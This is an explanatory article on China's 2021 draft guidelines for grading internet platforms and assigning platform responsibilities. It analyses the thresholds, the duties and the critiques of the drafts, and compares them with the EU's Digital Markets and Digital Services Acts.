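# China's 2021 draft guidelines on classifying internet platforms and on platform responsibilities

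## What were the two drafts, and which companies would they have covered?

On 29 October 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which regulates competition, consumer protection and online trading in China, published two linked drafts on internet platforms and asked for comments. The draft Guidelines for Classification and Grading of Internet Platforms (the classification draft) sorted platforms into six types and three grades. The draft Guidelines for Implementing the Primary Responsibility of Internet Platforms (the responsibility draft) listed platforms' duties, with the heaviest on the largest platforms. In Chinese regulation, "primary responsibility" (主体责任) means that a company must itself police what happens on its service. Comments closed on 8 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for Implementing Subject Responsibilities on Internet Platforms*.

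China had already defined a platform in antitrust guidelines of 7 February 2021. The State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission (国务院反垄断委员会, 2021) described it as a form of business that uses network technology to let two or more interdependent groups, such as shoppers and shops on a retail site, interact under common rules and create value together. The shops are business users (平台内经营者), firms that sell through someone else's platform. *Antitrust Guidelines for the Platform Economy* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls these the first antitrust guidelines in the world to focus on the platform economy. The Commission kept the guidelines within the existing Anti-Monopoly Law, so SAMR still had to prove its case against each company separately.

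SAMR fined two very large platforms in 2021. In April it fined the online shopping group Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan, 4% of its 2019 sales in China. In October, three weeks before the drafts, it fined the food delivery company Meituan about 3.442 billion yuan, 3% of its 2020 sales. *中国におけるデジタルプラットフォーム事業者の規制強化* (川島, 2022), a study by Fujio Kawashima of Kobe University, recounts that both companies had forced merchants to choose between them and their rivals. The Alibaba case took only three and a half months, but SAMR had to define a market and show that Alibaba dominated it, abused its position and harmed competition. Under the drafts, by contrast, a platform's duties would have followed from its grade.

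SAMR also raised primary responsibility in the Alibaba case. Along with the fine, it published a letter making 16 requests of the company, and one group of these came under the heading of strictly carrying out its primary responsibility as a platform. Three days later, SAMR, the tax administration and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and personal data, summoned 34 leading platforms and gave them much the same instructions.

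Guidelines have little legal force in China because, unlike statutes, regulations and formal ministerial rules, they cannot create penalties. Anhui province's market regulator (安徽省市场监督管理局) stated in its 2024 guide for online traders, *网络交易经营行为合规指引*, that the guide was no basis for enforcement and that the law prevailed wherever the two differed. That guide is provincial and came later, but the wording of the classification draft also suggests little legal force. SAMR cited no statute as the draft's basis and attached no penalty to any grade.

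A company would still have been unwise to ignore the drafts. 川島 notes that SAMR was enforcing along the lines of the February guidelines from December 2020, when those guidelines were also only a draft.

### Six types of platform

SAMR sorted platforms by what they connect people with. The names and sub-types below follow DigiChina's English translation of the *Guidelines for Internet Platform Categorization and Grading*, which includes SAMR's Chinese text.

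| Type | Connects people with | Sub-types | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online sales | Goods | 3 | General stores, specialist stores, grocery group-buying |
| Life services | Services | 5 | Ride-hailing, travel booking, food delivery, housekeeping |
| Social and entertainment | Other people | 6 | Messaging, games, live streaming, short video |
| Information | Information | 5 | News portals, search engines, user-generated content |
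| Financial services | Capital | 5 | Payments, consumer loans, securities investment |
| Computing applications | Computing power | 7 | Operating systems, app stores, cloud computing |

That makes 31 sub-types, and the lists are open-ended. For example, SAMR included children's education among the functions of life services but didn't give it a sub-type.

The sub-types in the last row include makers of smart devices, sellers of accounting and management software, and providers of domain-name services. Accounting software does not seem to bring two interdependent groups together, so SAMR's list was broader than the Commission's definition of a platform from eight months earlier. The Chinese label for the app store entry means "app stores", but the description beneath it concerns designing and coding apps. In the English translation, the label is only "application software", so a reader relying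 on it could conclude that SAMR had left app stores out.

A platform's type affected its grade only at the top level, which required core business in at least two of the six types. The way SAMR divided the types could therefore decide whether a platform reached the top grade. A company offering ride-hailing and food delivery would have only one type, because both counted as life services. A music service that also hosts radio programmes might have two, because SAMR put songs and films under social and entertainment, and radio and audio sharing under information.

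### Three grades

| Test | Super platform (超级平台) | Large platform (大型平台) | Small or medium platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual active users in China, previous year | At least 500 million | At least 50 million | "A certain" number |
| Business | Core business in at least two of the six types | A prominent main business | Some business |
| Market value or valuation, end of previous year | At least 1 trillion yuan | At least 100 billion yuan | Some value |
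| Ability to restrict merchants' contact with consumers | Exceedingly strong | Relatively strong | Some |

A platform had to pass all four tests to qualify for either of the upper grades. MLex's *China's draft guidelines provide classification for online platforms, outline responsibilities* (2021) converted the higher grade's threshold of 1 trillion yuan into $156 billion. The lower grade's threshold of 100 billion yuan is about $16 billion. Only users in China counted, so users of Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app in China, would have counted towards the 500 million, but not TikTok's users abroad.

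"Annual active" is also a generous measure. SAMR did not say what makes a user active, and on a loose reading anyone who opened an app once in the year would qualify. Yin Yuhan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writing about a similar test in China's data protection law, objects that opening an app is not the same as using it, and proposes adjusting the count for how often and how long people use the service (尹 2025, *个人信息守门人的角色定位与制度机理*).

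The classification draft appears to contain some drafting errors. In section 3.1, SAMR named three grading criteria: users, types of business and restrictive ability. The table that follows and the full definitions of the two upper grades include a fourth, economic value, so four is the sensible reading. In the definition of a large platform, SAMR first required "relatively broad" categories of business and then explained this as having one prominent main business, which is nearly the opposite.

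Restrictive ability (限制能力) is a more serious difficulty. SAMR defined it as a platform's ability to restrict or obstruct merchants' contact with consumers, but offered no way to measure it or to tell "exceedingly strong" from "relatively strong". Of the four tests, it is the closest to market power and the only one a company could not check for itself. Because a platform had to pass all four, this test alone could decide the result. A company with 600 million users and a value of 2 trillion yuan could argue that its hold over merchants was only relatively strong. SAMR had better measures available but used none of them here. For judging whether a platform dominates its market, the February guidelines list shares of transactions, active users, clicks and time spent, along with the cost to merchants of switching to a rival, as 川島 sets out.

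The classification draft also contained no procedure for designation. It did not specify whether companies would have graded themselves or waited for a decision from SAMR, how they could have contested a grade, or how long a grade would have lasted. SAMR allowed a valuation in place of market value for unlisted companies, but did not specify who would carry it out or what method they would use.

It is unclear whether SAMR meant to grade apps or companies. It assessed "the platform" by users, business types and market value, but users are counted for an app and market value is measured for a company. KrASIA's *China's market regulator is designing new regulations for mega platforms* listed the apps WeChat, Taobao, Douyin and Meituan as the likely super platforms, though Taobao, a shopping site owned by Alibaba, has no share price of its own. Alibaba would easily pass the two-type test if all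 its businesses counted together, whereas grading by app would exclude any single-purpose service, however many people used it.

Requiring a platform to meet all four tests also produces odd results in the lower grades. A service with 400 million users in China and a valuation of 90 billion yuan would miss the large grade only because of its valuation, and would fall into the bottom grade with a local delivery app.

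尹 objects more broadly that the two drafts used a single standard for who was covered while pursuing different regulatory aims. Market value makes sense in a rule about market dominance, but the number of users matters more if the aim is to stop merchants on a platform from breaking the law, or the platform from harming consumers. On that view, a consumer protection rule should cover the 400-million-user service.

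Market value is also volatile. Suppose a company has 600 million users in China, delivery and payment businesses, a very strong hold over its merchants, and 6 billion shares. At 200 yuan a share on 31 December, it is worth 1.2 trillion yuan and is a super platform for the following year. If the price falls to 150 yuan by the end of that year, the company is worth 900 billion yuan and drops to the large grade, even though its users and its hold over merchants haven't changed. To remain a super platform, it would need a share price of about 167 yuan on that single date, since SAMR did not provide for averaging over several years. A company listed in Hong Kong or New York could even change grade because of the exchange rate.

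### Which threshold brought the heaviest duties?

Whether that fall would have relieved the invented company of any duties depends on the responsibility draft, and published accounts of that draft conflict. It places its heaviest duties on "super-large platforms" (超大型平台). The Chinese text of the classification draft never uses that term and calls its top grade 超级平台, "super platform". English accounts make the two labels even harder to distinguish. Mok (2021), in *Guidelines for Implementing Entity Responsibilities of Internet Platforms*, describes requirements for "mega platforms" in nine areas, from fair competition to security audits. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes a ban on using business users' non-public data that applies to "super large platforms".

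Most press reports treated the labels as equivalent. MLex and The Record's *China proposes special rules for “super large” internet platforms* both defined super-large platforms as those with more than 500 million yearly active users and a value of at least 1 trillion yuan.

In *Converging Proposals for Platform Regulation in China, the EU, and U.S* (2022), Hou, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Han, a doctoral candidate there, reject the higher figures. They argue that SAMR set different thresholds for super and large platforms in one draft but regulated the two without distinction in the other, so the threshold that counted was the one for large platforms.

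Their reading is probably right. If SAMR had meant only the top grade, it would have had little reason not to use the companion draft's term for it. The press reports are also easy to explain as a mistake, since a reporter on a deadline would naturally assume that "super platform" in one document and "super-large platform" in the other meant the same thing.

The lower threshold is better supported but not established, because Hou and Han do not quote the responsibility draft's definition of a super-large platform, which would settle the matter. They also misstate another part of the test. Their table lists business in at least two sub-categories of service as a requirement for both grades, but SAMR required super platforms to have business in two of the six main types and large platforms to have only a prominent main business.

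If it is correct, the share price in the worked example hardly matters, because the company has the same duties whether it is worth 1.2 trillion yuan or 900 billion. It would have to lose more than nine-tenths of its original value before those duties stopped applying.

### How many companies?

The choice of threshold changes the coverage more than fourfold. Using statistics from the China Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team, Hou and Han count 23 Chinese platforms that might reach at least the large grade. Five of those also meet the test for super platforms:

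- Tencent, the owner of WeChat
- Alibaba
- Meituan
- ByteDance
- Ant Group, the payments and finance company affiliated with Alibaba

The heaviest duties would have applied to five well-known companies under the higher threshold, and to 18 more under the lower one, which Hou and Han do not name. These counts are estimates, since nobody can say how SAMR would have judged restrictive ability, and two of the five, ByteDance and Ant, had no share price on which to base a valuation.

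Hou and Han add that the total could approach 30 with foreign companies that have a strong presence in China, such as Google, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle. Apple and Microsoft are plausible, but Google and Oracle are doubtful under a test that counts only users in China. The country has blocked Google's main services for years, and Oracle sells mostly to businesses, so it is unlikely to have 50 million active users there. The domestic figure of 23 is safer. Even that is enough for Hou and Han to complain that SAMR had included too many companies, though SAMR had invited 34 to its meeting on platform conduct that April.

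## What would the platforms have had to do?

SAMR's draft set duties for super-large platforms in nine areas, and other duties for platforms of every size. Mok lists the nine areas as fair competition, equal governance, an open ecosystem, data management, internal governance, risk assessment, risk prevention, security audits and the promotion of innovation. This section relies on summaries by lawyers and reporters, who wrote a lot about competition and data but very little about governance or audits.

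Hou and Han find only four specific obligations in the draft. A super-large platform would have been barred from using its business users' data to compete with them, favouring its own products over theirs (self-preferencing), and requiring people to take one of its services to get another (tying). It would also have had to make its services work with those of other platforms (interoperability). All four obligations concern competition and would fit within the first three of Mok's areas.

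### Competition

The draft guidelines would have barred platforms from using merchants' non-public data, without justification, to compete with those merchants, according to Xu and Sun in *Digital Markets Regulation Handbook*, a guide from Cleary Gottlieb. A company that runs a marketplace and also sells on it can see things about its competitors that an ordinary shop can't, such as what shoppers searched for, which products they put in the basket and then abandoned, and the price at which they came back.

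That wording would still let a platform study prices and reviews, which are public, and use private sales data to detect fraud or plan deliveries, since neither involves competing with the merchant. It is less clear what would count as a justification. The merchant's agreement is the obvious candidate, but the platform writes the terms that merchants accept when they open a shop. If a clause in those terms were enough, any platform could exempt itself from the ban.

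Euronews (2021) reported that super-large platforms should follow principles of fairness when offering services. The specific rule on equal treatment was against self-preferencing. Xu and Sun (2024), in a later edition of the handbook, read both this rule and the interoperability duty as applying whatever the effect on competition. That would have been a large change, because under the Anti-Monopoly Law SAMR can presume harm to competition only for the most serious conduct, such as price-fixing cartels. On their reading, a platform that pushed its own products up the search results would have breached the draft even if its rivals' sales hadn't changed.

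A rule that applies regardless of a practice's effects can still allow a defence. Xu and Sun think a company could have defended itself only where a provision contained a qualifier such as "without justifiable reasons" or "reasonable". The data rule had such a qualifier, but they mention none for self-preferencing. A grocery platform might therefore have been unable to defend ranking its own vegetables first by arguing that they arrived fresher.

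According to Mok, super-large platforms would have had two duties in the open ecosystem area. They would have had to "promote" interoperability with other platforms' services, as long as this was secure and protected the rights of those involved. They would also have had to make it easy for other qualified operators and users to access their services, unless they had a legitimate and reasonable reason not to.

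"Promote" is a weak verb. A company that held talks with a rival but reached no agreement could say that it had promoted interoperability, so Xu and Sun probably overstate the duty when they describe it as one to "ensure" interoperability. The access duty is firmer, although in practice the platform would probably have decided which operators were qualified.

Even a weak duty would have mattered in China, where the big platforms had closed themselves off from one another. For years, WeChat users could not open Taobao links in the app, and Taobao generally did not accept WeChat Pay. In September 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had told companies to stop blocking each other's links, so SAMR was joining a campaign already under way.

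### Data and algorithms

NDTV reported that, under the draft, super-large platforms should not obtain data without users' consent and should be transparent when they use big data to recommend products. The Record reported that SAMR also wanted them to meet higher data security standards. Much of this was already law or soon would be. The Personal Information Protection Law, which applies to companies of every size, took effect on 1 November 2021, three days after SAMR published the draft.

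Taken literally, the consent rule would have been stricter than that law. Article 13 of the law lets a company handle personal data without consent in several situations, such as when it needs the data to carry out a contract with the person. A food delivery company, for example, can use a customer's address to deliver an order without asking for separate permission. SAMR probably didn't want to remove these exceptions, and it could not have overridden a statute with guidelines. The consent rule was probably shorthand for the existing law.

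Requiring consent also makes interoperability harder. If a messaging service opens to a rival, the two may have to exchange contact lists and account details belonging to people who agreed to deal with only one of them. Mok's proviso about protecting the rights of those involved presumably covers this, but it would also have given a reluctant platform a respectable reason to refuse.

"Transparent" recommendations could mean several things. Telling shoppers that a list is personalised has almost no downside for a company. Publishing the main factors behind a ranking has a bigger one, because merchants will try to game them. A company could also describe its system in full to a regulator, but shoppers would learn nothing from that.

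Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law already requires companies to make automated decisions transparent. When a company uses such decisions to target marketing, it must also offer people an option that does not depend on their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. On 27 August, the CAC opened its own draft rules on recommendation algorithms for comment, available in English in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). A shopping platform would therefore have had to satisfy two regulators over the same product recommendations.

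Neither Hou and Han nor Xu and Sun report a separate rule in the responsibility draft on algorithmic price discrimination. This practice is widely resented in China, where it is known as 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regular customers". For example, a platform might offer the same hotel room on the same evening for 480 yuan to someone who books every month and 420 yuan to a newcomer.

A rule against this in the draft would have added little, because Article 24 forbids companies to use automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. The February antitrust guidelines also treat prices based on a customer's habits or ability to pay as a possible abuse by a dominant company, though they allow discounts for new users over a reasonable period. The hotel site could defend the 420 yuan as a welcome offer. It would have more trouble if it raised the newcomer's price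 to 480 as soon as it learned that the customer doesn't compare prices.

### Governance, audits and Article 58

The remaining areas are internal governance, risk assessment, risk prevention, security audits and innovation. The Record describes the risk duties as "comprehensive risk reviews". The English summaries don't specify how often the reviews and audits were due or whether an outside firm had to carry them out. This makes the burden hard to judge, since a yearly audit by an outside firm would be much more demanding than an internal check whenever management thinks one is needed.

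Some of these duties overlapped with existing law. The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to audit regularly how they handle personal data, and to write an assessment before certain risky activities, such as handling sensitive data. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires regular risk assessments from companies that handle data the state classes as important. SAMR's proposed duties may have gone beyond these laws to cover risks unrelated to data, such as unsafe goods or fraud by merchants.

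The duty to promote innovation differs from the other duties because it is hard to see how SAMR could have found a company in breach of it, unless the company had to do something measurable, such as spend a set share of its revenue on research.

For internal governance, the nearest existing rule is Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law. It applies to companies that provide important platform services, have a huge number of users and run complex businesses, and the legislature attached no figures to any of these. Such a company must:

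- set up a compliance system, and an independent body made up mainly of outsiders to supervise how it handles personal data
- write fair rules for how the businesses on its platform handle personal data
- stop serving businesses that seriously break the law in handling it
- publish regular reports on its own data protection

The middle two duties are the clearest examples of primary responsibility, because they require the company to make rules for other businesses and punish them for breaking the law.

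尹 writes that Article 58 is worded so abstractly that, unlike most of the law's rules of conduct, it has been difficult to put into practice. 尹 adds that lawyers have not been able to settle whether the article treats the platform as a "quasi-regulator", which helps the state supervise others, or as a "quasi-monopolist", which the state needs to restrain. 尹 argues for the first reading.

Throughout the nine areas, SAMR both distrusted the platforms and relied on them. In the rule against self-preferencing, it treated a platform as a company that would abuse its position if it could, but for risk prevention it would have relied on the same company to keep order. If a platform removed a merchant for selling fakes, SAMR would have needed to find out whether the platform was doing its duty or getting rid of a competitor to its own brand.

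The CAC took almost four years to propose detailed rules for the first of Article 58's duties, which is to set up a supervisory body. The rules, proposed in September 2025, cover the outside members' qualifications, their terms and the grounds for dismissing them (MLex, 2025). The CAC also proposed that the authorities publish a list of the platforms that must have such a body, so that companies would no longer have to work out from words like "huge" and "complex" whether the article applied to them.

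### Duties on platforms of every size

Xu and Sun say that the two drafts also touched on consumer protection, intellectual property, privacy, cybersecurity and credit rating. Only privacy and cybersecurity clearly fit into the nine areas, so the other three topics probably belonged to the part of the responsibility draft that applied to every platform. "Credit rating" most likely means the ratings that customers give merchants. China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, already requires shopping platforms to run a review system and forbids them from deleting customers' reviews.

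Under Articles 16 and 17, platforms were to comply with the Anti-Monopoly Law and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as they already had to. Hou and Han therefore leave both articles out of their count of real obligations.

It is less clear whether the largest platforms would have had extra duties to workers. Euronews reported that SAMR would expect them to treat workers better, but Mok's nine areas do not include labour. Most likely, the duty applied to all platforms, and reporters described it as a duty on the largest because they were writing about Alibaba and Tencent.

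The treatment of workers was a pressing subject in 2021 because of food delivery. Most riders were not employees of the platforms, but the platforms' software set their routes and deadlines, and riders often had to ride dangerously to meet those deadlines. In July, SAMR and six other agencies had issued guidance telling food delivery platforms to make sure that riders earned at least the local minimum wage, and not to base targets on the strictest times an algorithm could produce. A duty to treat workers properly would therefore have been familiar to Meituan, but newer to platforms that supply cleaners or drivers, which the July guidance did not cover.

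### A marketplace with its own brand and payment service

The competition duties are easier to judge in a single case, such as a hypothetical company that runs a super-large marketplace where thousands of merchants sell household goods. The company also sells kettles there under its own brand and owns a payment service.

| What the company does | Under the responsibility draft | Under the Anti-Monopoly Law in 2021 |
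| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a merchant's private sales data to design and price its own kettle | Forbidden without justification | No specific ban, so SAMR would have to prove an abuse of dominance |
| Adds a bonus to its own kettle's score in search results | Forbidden | No specific ban. The rule on discrimination protects trading partners, and a company's own brand is not clearly one |
| Makes merchants use its payment service in order to open a shop | Forbidden | Forbidden if the company is dominant and has no good reason |
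| Keeps rival payment services out of the checkout | May have to admit them | Forbidden if the company is dominant and has no good reason to refuse |

The statute already named tying and refusal to deal as abuses, and for both, SAMR dropped the need to prove dominance. The rules on data and self-preferencing went further, because the statute named neither practice.

The data rule would have been the hardest to enforce. Suppose a merchant sells a kettle for 120 yuan. If the company's staff saw in the merchant's data that most shoppers who abandoned it went on to buy one for less than 100 yuan, and then launched their own at 99, they would have broken the rule. Launching the same kettle at 99 yuan would have been legal if they had chosen the price by looking at other kettles on the site. SAMR could tell the cases apart only from records of who had opened the merchant's data. The governance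 and audit duties might have helped if they had required the company to keep such records and let someone outside the kettle business check them.

Some self-preferencing is easy to identify. Suppose the search system gives the merchant's kettle 90 points for price, ratings and delivery speed, and the company's own kettle 82. A 10-point bonus for the company's brand would raise its kettle to 92 and put it at the top of the page. The draft would have forbidden that bonus. But the company could get the same result without a bonus by giving more weight to next-day delivery, if only goods stored in its own warehouses arrive that fast. The same formula would then apply to every kettle, and shoppers do like fast delivery, so a bare ban on self-preferencing doesn't settle whether this is allowed.

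The tying and interoperability duties affect the payment service differently. The company could comply with the ban on tying by also accepting bank cards, while still refusing every rival payment app. Xu and Sun think interoperability might have required it to offer several electronic payment options at the checkout, including those of rivals. Mok's version of the duty depends on security, so the company could perhaps have refused an app with poor fraud protection, but it would have struggled to justify excluding all rival apps on that ground.

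### Penalties and appeals

It is not clear what SAMR could have done if the company had kept its bonus of 10 points. Xu and Sun found the penalties and remedies uncertain. Other drafts from the same months were much more specific about penalties. SAMR's August 2021 draft on unfair online competition provided for fines of up to 5 million yuan for most violations. In November, the CAC's draft on network data proposed fines of up to 10 million yuan and powers to suspend a business or revoke its licence.

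Since guidelines cannot create penalties, SAMR would have needed to find a breach of some other law before it could fine anyone. It could have done so where a duty repeated a statute. A dominant marketplace that forced merchants to use its payment service would have faced the usual Anti-Monopoly Law fine of 1% to 10% of its yearly sales. Breaches of the most original duties would have been the hardest to punish. The rule on self-preferencing, for example, had no such statute behind it unless SAMR could also prove dominance and harm, which the draft was supposed to make unnecessary.

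SAMR could still have pressed companies informally, as it had in April 2021. A company's rights matter more when the pressure is informal, and Xu and Sun could not tell what procedural safeguards the drafts would have offered. Before SAMR penalises a company under the Anti-Monopoly Law, it must tell the company the facts and reasons, hear its defence and hold a hearing if the company asks for one. The company can then appeal to a higher authority or go to court, but few have tried and none have succeeded. A company that SAMR had merely "guided" would have been in an even weaker position, because Chinese courts do not hear challenges to administrative guidance.

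## How close were the drafts to the EU's Digital Markets Act?

The competition duties in SAMR's drafts closely resemble those in the EU's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), and the two drafts are often called a Chinese version of it. The Act places duties in advance on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The regulator does not have to prove harm in each case.

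In October 2021, SAMR's officials had only the proposal for the Act to work from, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published in December 2020. According to European Sources Online, the member states agreed their position on 25 November 2021, the European Parliament followed on 15 December, and the Act entered into force on 1 November 2022. The proposal's financial thresholds were €6.5 billion of turnover or €65 billion of market value, which lawmakers later raised to €7.5 billion and €75 billion. The proposal also covered eight types of service rather than the Act's ten and, unlike the Act, did not require messaging apps to connect with one another.

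### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The Act covers only ten "core platform services": online intermediation (such as marketplaces, app stores and booking sites), search engines, social networks, video sharing, messaging, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Under Article 3, a company qualifies as a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a core platform service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and holds an entrenched position or is likely to hold one soon.

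Those conditions would be slow to prove, so the Commission presumes them from numbers:

- **Impact:** EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service on offer in at least three member states
- **Gateway:** at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- **Entrenched position:** those user numbers in each of the last three years

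A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that its service is an exception. In 2023 the Commission accepted this argument for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, agreeing that they were not important gateways despite their size, which is why Samsung is not a gatekeeper.

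After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company whose service misses the thresholds. In June 2026, it took the preliminary view that it should do this for Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud providers in the EU (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). By October it had a draft decision, which it planned to adopt in November (Stan, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, 2026). SAMR's drafts did not give it a similar power over platforms that don't meet its four tests.

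The Act also settles several questions that SAMR left open. The Commission designates the whole corporate group but lists the particular services that must comply, so it measures value for the group and counts users for each service. A group cannot avoid the rules by splitting one service into several. Companies can still dispute what counts as one service. Apple argued that its App Stores on different devices were separate services, but lost in the EU's General Court in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

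Share prices also matter less in the EU. The Commission uses a company's average market value over the year, accepts turnover as an alternative, and reviews each gatekeeper at least every three years. A gatekeeper keeps its duties until the Commission changes its decision, so a one-day fall in its share price at the end of December would not remove them.

| | Digital Markets Act | SAMR's drafts |
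| --- | --- | --- |
| Services covered | Ten listed types | Six types with 31 sub-types, open-ended |
| Users | 45 million a month, plus 10,000 business users a year | 50 million a year (large) or 500 million (super) |
| Financial measure | EU turnover of €7.5 billion or market value of €75 billion | Market value of 100 billion yuan, about €13.5 billion (large), or 1 trillion yuan, about €135 billion (super) |
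| Qualitative test | Impact, gateway and entrenched position, presumed from the numbers | Power to restrict merchants' contact with consumers, on top of the numbers |
| Designation | By the Commission, with a chance to rebut and a right to go to court | No procedure |
| Duties | Detailed rules on competition and data | Four specific competition duties, plus governance, risk and audit |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat offence | None of their own |
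| Legal force | Binding law | Draft guidelines |

In the EU, the Commission does not have to prove that a service is a gateway if the numerical thresholds are met. SAMR would have had to judge a platform's power over merchants even when the platform met the thresholds in the Chinese drafts.

The EU has also used its penalties. In April 2025 the Commission imposed its first fines under the Act, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta, the owner of Facebook. If it finds that a company has breached the Act three times within eight years, it can order the company to sell part of its business or temporarily ban it from buying others.

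### The duties compared

The rule on merchants' data is the closest match. Like SAMR's draft, Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act bans gatekeepers from using business users' non-public data to compete with them, but it omits the draft's exception for justified use. It also covers aggregated data. If a marketplace added up the sales of 40 kettle merchants, saw that red kettles sold fastest and chose red for its own kettle as a result, it would break the EU rule. Under SAMR's draft, it could at least argue that the total revealed nothing about any one merchant.

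SAMR's ban on self-preferencing was broader and less precise than the EU's. Article 6(5) applies to ranking and related indexing and crawling, whereas a general ban could also cover charging the platform's own shop a lower commission. But the EU text is more useful in a hard case, such as a marketplace that favours next-day delivery in its rankings because only its own warehouses can offer it. Gatekeepers must rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions, so the Commission can ask whether that weighting is fair to merchants who store their goods elsewhere.

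SAMR's ban on tying was also broader, because it applied to services in general. Article 5(8) of the DMA only stops a gatekeeper from making people sign up for one core platform service in order to use another. Payment is not a core platform service, so the EU needed a separate rule, Article 5(7), to stop gatekeepers from forcing their payment services on business users. The broader ban suited China, where the two main payment apps, Alipay and WeChat Pay, grew out of a shopping company and a messaging app.

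The regimes differ most on interoperability. Under Article 7, a designated messaging service must make text messages and file sharing between individuals work with rival services first, then group chats within two years and calls within four. It must do this free of charge, meet a rival's reasonable request within three months and preserve its level of encryption. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give other companies the same access to a phone's operating system features as their own products get. SAMR's proposed duty to "promote" interoperability, as Mok describes it, was much weaker, but it covered services of every kind. It could have helped with shopping links that a messaging app blocks, which the Act has no specific rule on.

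Hou and Han's list of the specific obligations SAMR proposed does not include data portability, which lets people take their data to another service. Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act gives users free, continuous and real-time access to their data, and Article 6(10) gives business users similar access to theirs. China's Personal Information Protection Law already let individuals ask a company to transfer their personal data, under conditions set by the CAC. That law would not have helped a merchant move years of sales records to a rival marketplace, because most of those records are not the merchant's personal data.

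### The other European model

The comparison with the Digital Markets Act covers only part of SAMR's draft. On the day in December 2020 that the Commission proposed that act, it also proposed what became the Digital Services Act. This second law deals with illegal content, unsafe goods and other harms on online services. Its strictest duties apply to "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the risks their services create. They must also take steps to reduce those risks and pay for a yearly independent audit.

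Three of Mok's nine areas (risk assessment, risk prevention and security audits) seem much closer to this second law than to the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Markets Act has no general duty to assess risks, and the audit in its Article 15 covers only how a gatekeeper profiles consumers. Fair competition, equal governance and the open ecosystem match the Digital Markets Act better. Data management and internal governance have parallels in both laws, and the duty to promote innovation has none in either.

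The structure of SAMR's drafts also resembles that of the Digital Services Act, which sets basic duties for online services generally and adds more for the largest, whereas the Digital Markets Act imposes duties only on gatekeepers. The vocabulary is similar too. Chinese lawyers usually translate "very large online platform" as 超大型在线平台, which is SAMR's "super-large platform" (超大型平台) with "online" added. That could be a coincidence, but SAMR had good reason to read both proposals.

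The "Chinese DMA" label is therefore about half right. It fits the rules that were newest in China, but it leaves out the duties that would have required platforms to police other people's conduct.

The EU's two laws also have different thresholds. Market value counts towards gatekeeper status but is irrelevant under the Digital Services Act, which covers Wikipedia, a non-profit with no market value. 尹 found that SAMR's single test lacked a similar separation. AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site, is a very large online platform in the EU, but Alibaba is not a gatekeeper there.

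### Hou and Han's criticisms

Hou and Han argue that SAMR missed the essence of the foreign laws. In their view, it covered every kind of service instead of only those where market power is likely to last, set its thresholds too low, and wrote duties that were too few and too vague.

Their complaint about coverage is partly right. SAMR did include areas outside the EU's list, such as payments, consumer loans and news publishing. But counting entries exaggerates the difference, because "online intermediation" alone takes in shops, app stores, hotel booking and food delivery, which SAMR divided among several sub-types. SAMR's list was not exhaustive either. DigiChina's text has no sub-type for web browsers, virtual assistants or online advertising, all of which are on the EU's list. (Hou and Han count 11 core platform services in the EU, but the Act has ten, and they name only ten themselves.)

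A platform whose type was on the list would have had the heaviest duties only if it was also large and had power over merchants. Hou and Han recommend the EU's list as a model, but following it would leave out payments. Two companies handle the great majority of mobile payments in China, so this is one of the services where lasting market power is easiest to find.

The criticism of the thresholds is stronger, at least for the large grade. Fifty million users a year is about 3.5% of China's population, whereas 45 million a month is about 10% of the EU's. The required market value was less than a fifth of the EU's €75 billion. The super grade's thresholds were higher than the EU's, since 500 million users is over a third of China's population and 1 trillion yuan is nearly twice the EU's required market value. Whether SAMR's thresholds were too low therefore depends on which grade carried the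 heaviest duties, and Hou and Han are probably right that it was the large grade.

The paper understates its case here because it gets the number of business types wrong. The actual test for a large platform would have covered more companies than the version the paper criticises.

For comparison, Hou and Han cite a forecast by Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, that 13 companies would fall under the EU Act. These were Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft, Airbnb, Oracle, PayPal, Salesforce, SAP, Vivendi, Yahoo and Zoom. The Commission has designated seven:

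- Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, in September 2023
- Booking, the hotel reservation company, in May 2024

The forecast was right about five companies but missed ByteDance and Booking. The Commission has not designated the other eight companies it listed. The decision on cloud services would not change the number of gatekeepers, because Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers. Hou and Han also cite the scholar Damien Geradin, who thought the EU should cover fewer than ten companies, as it now does.

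The Chinese estimate of 23 looks even higher next to the DMA's seven gatekeepers, though it might also have shrunk in practice. It is closer to the 19 services that the Commission designated under the Digital Services Act in its first round in April 2023. A threshold that catches about 20 platforms is reasonable for risk assessments and audits, but SAMR was wrong to use the same threshold for interoperability and self-preferencing.

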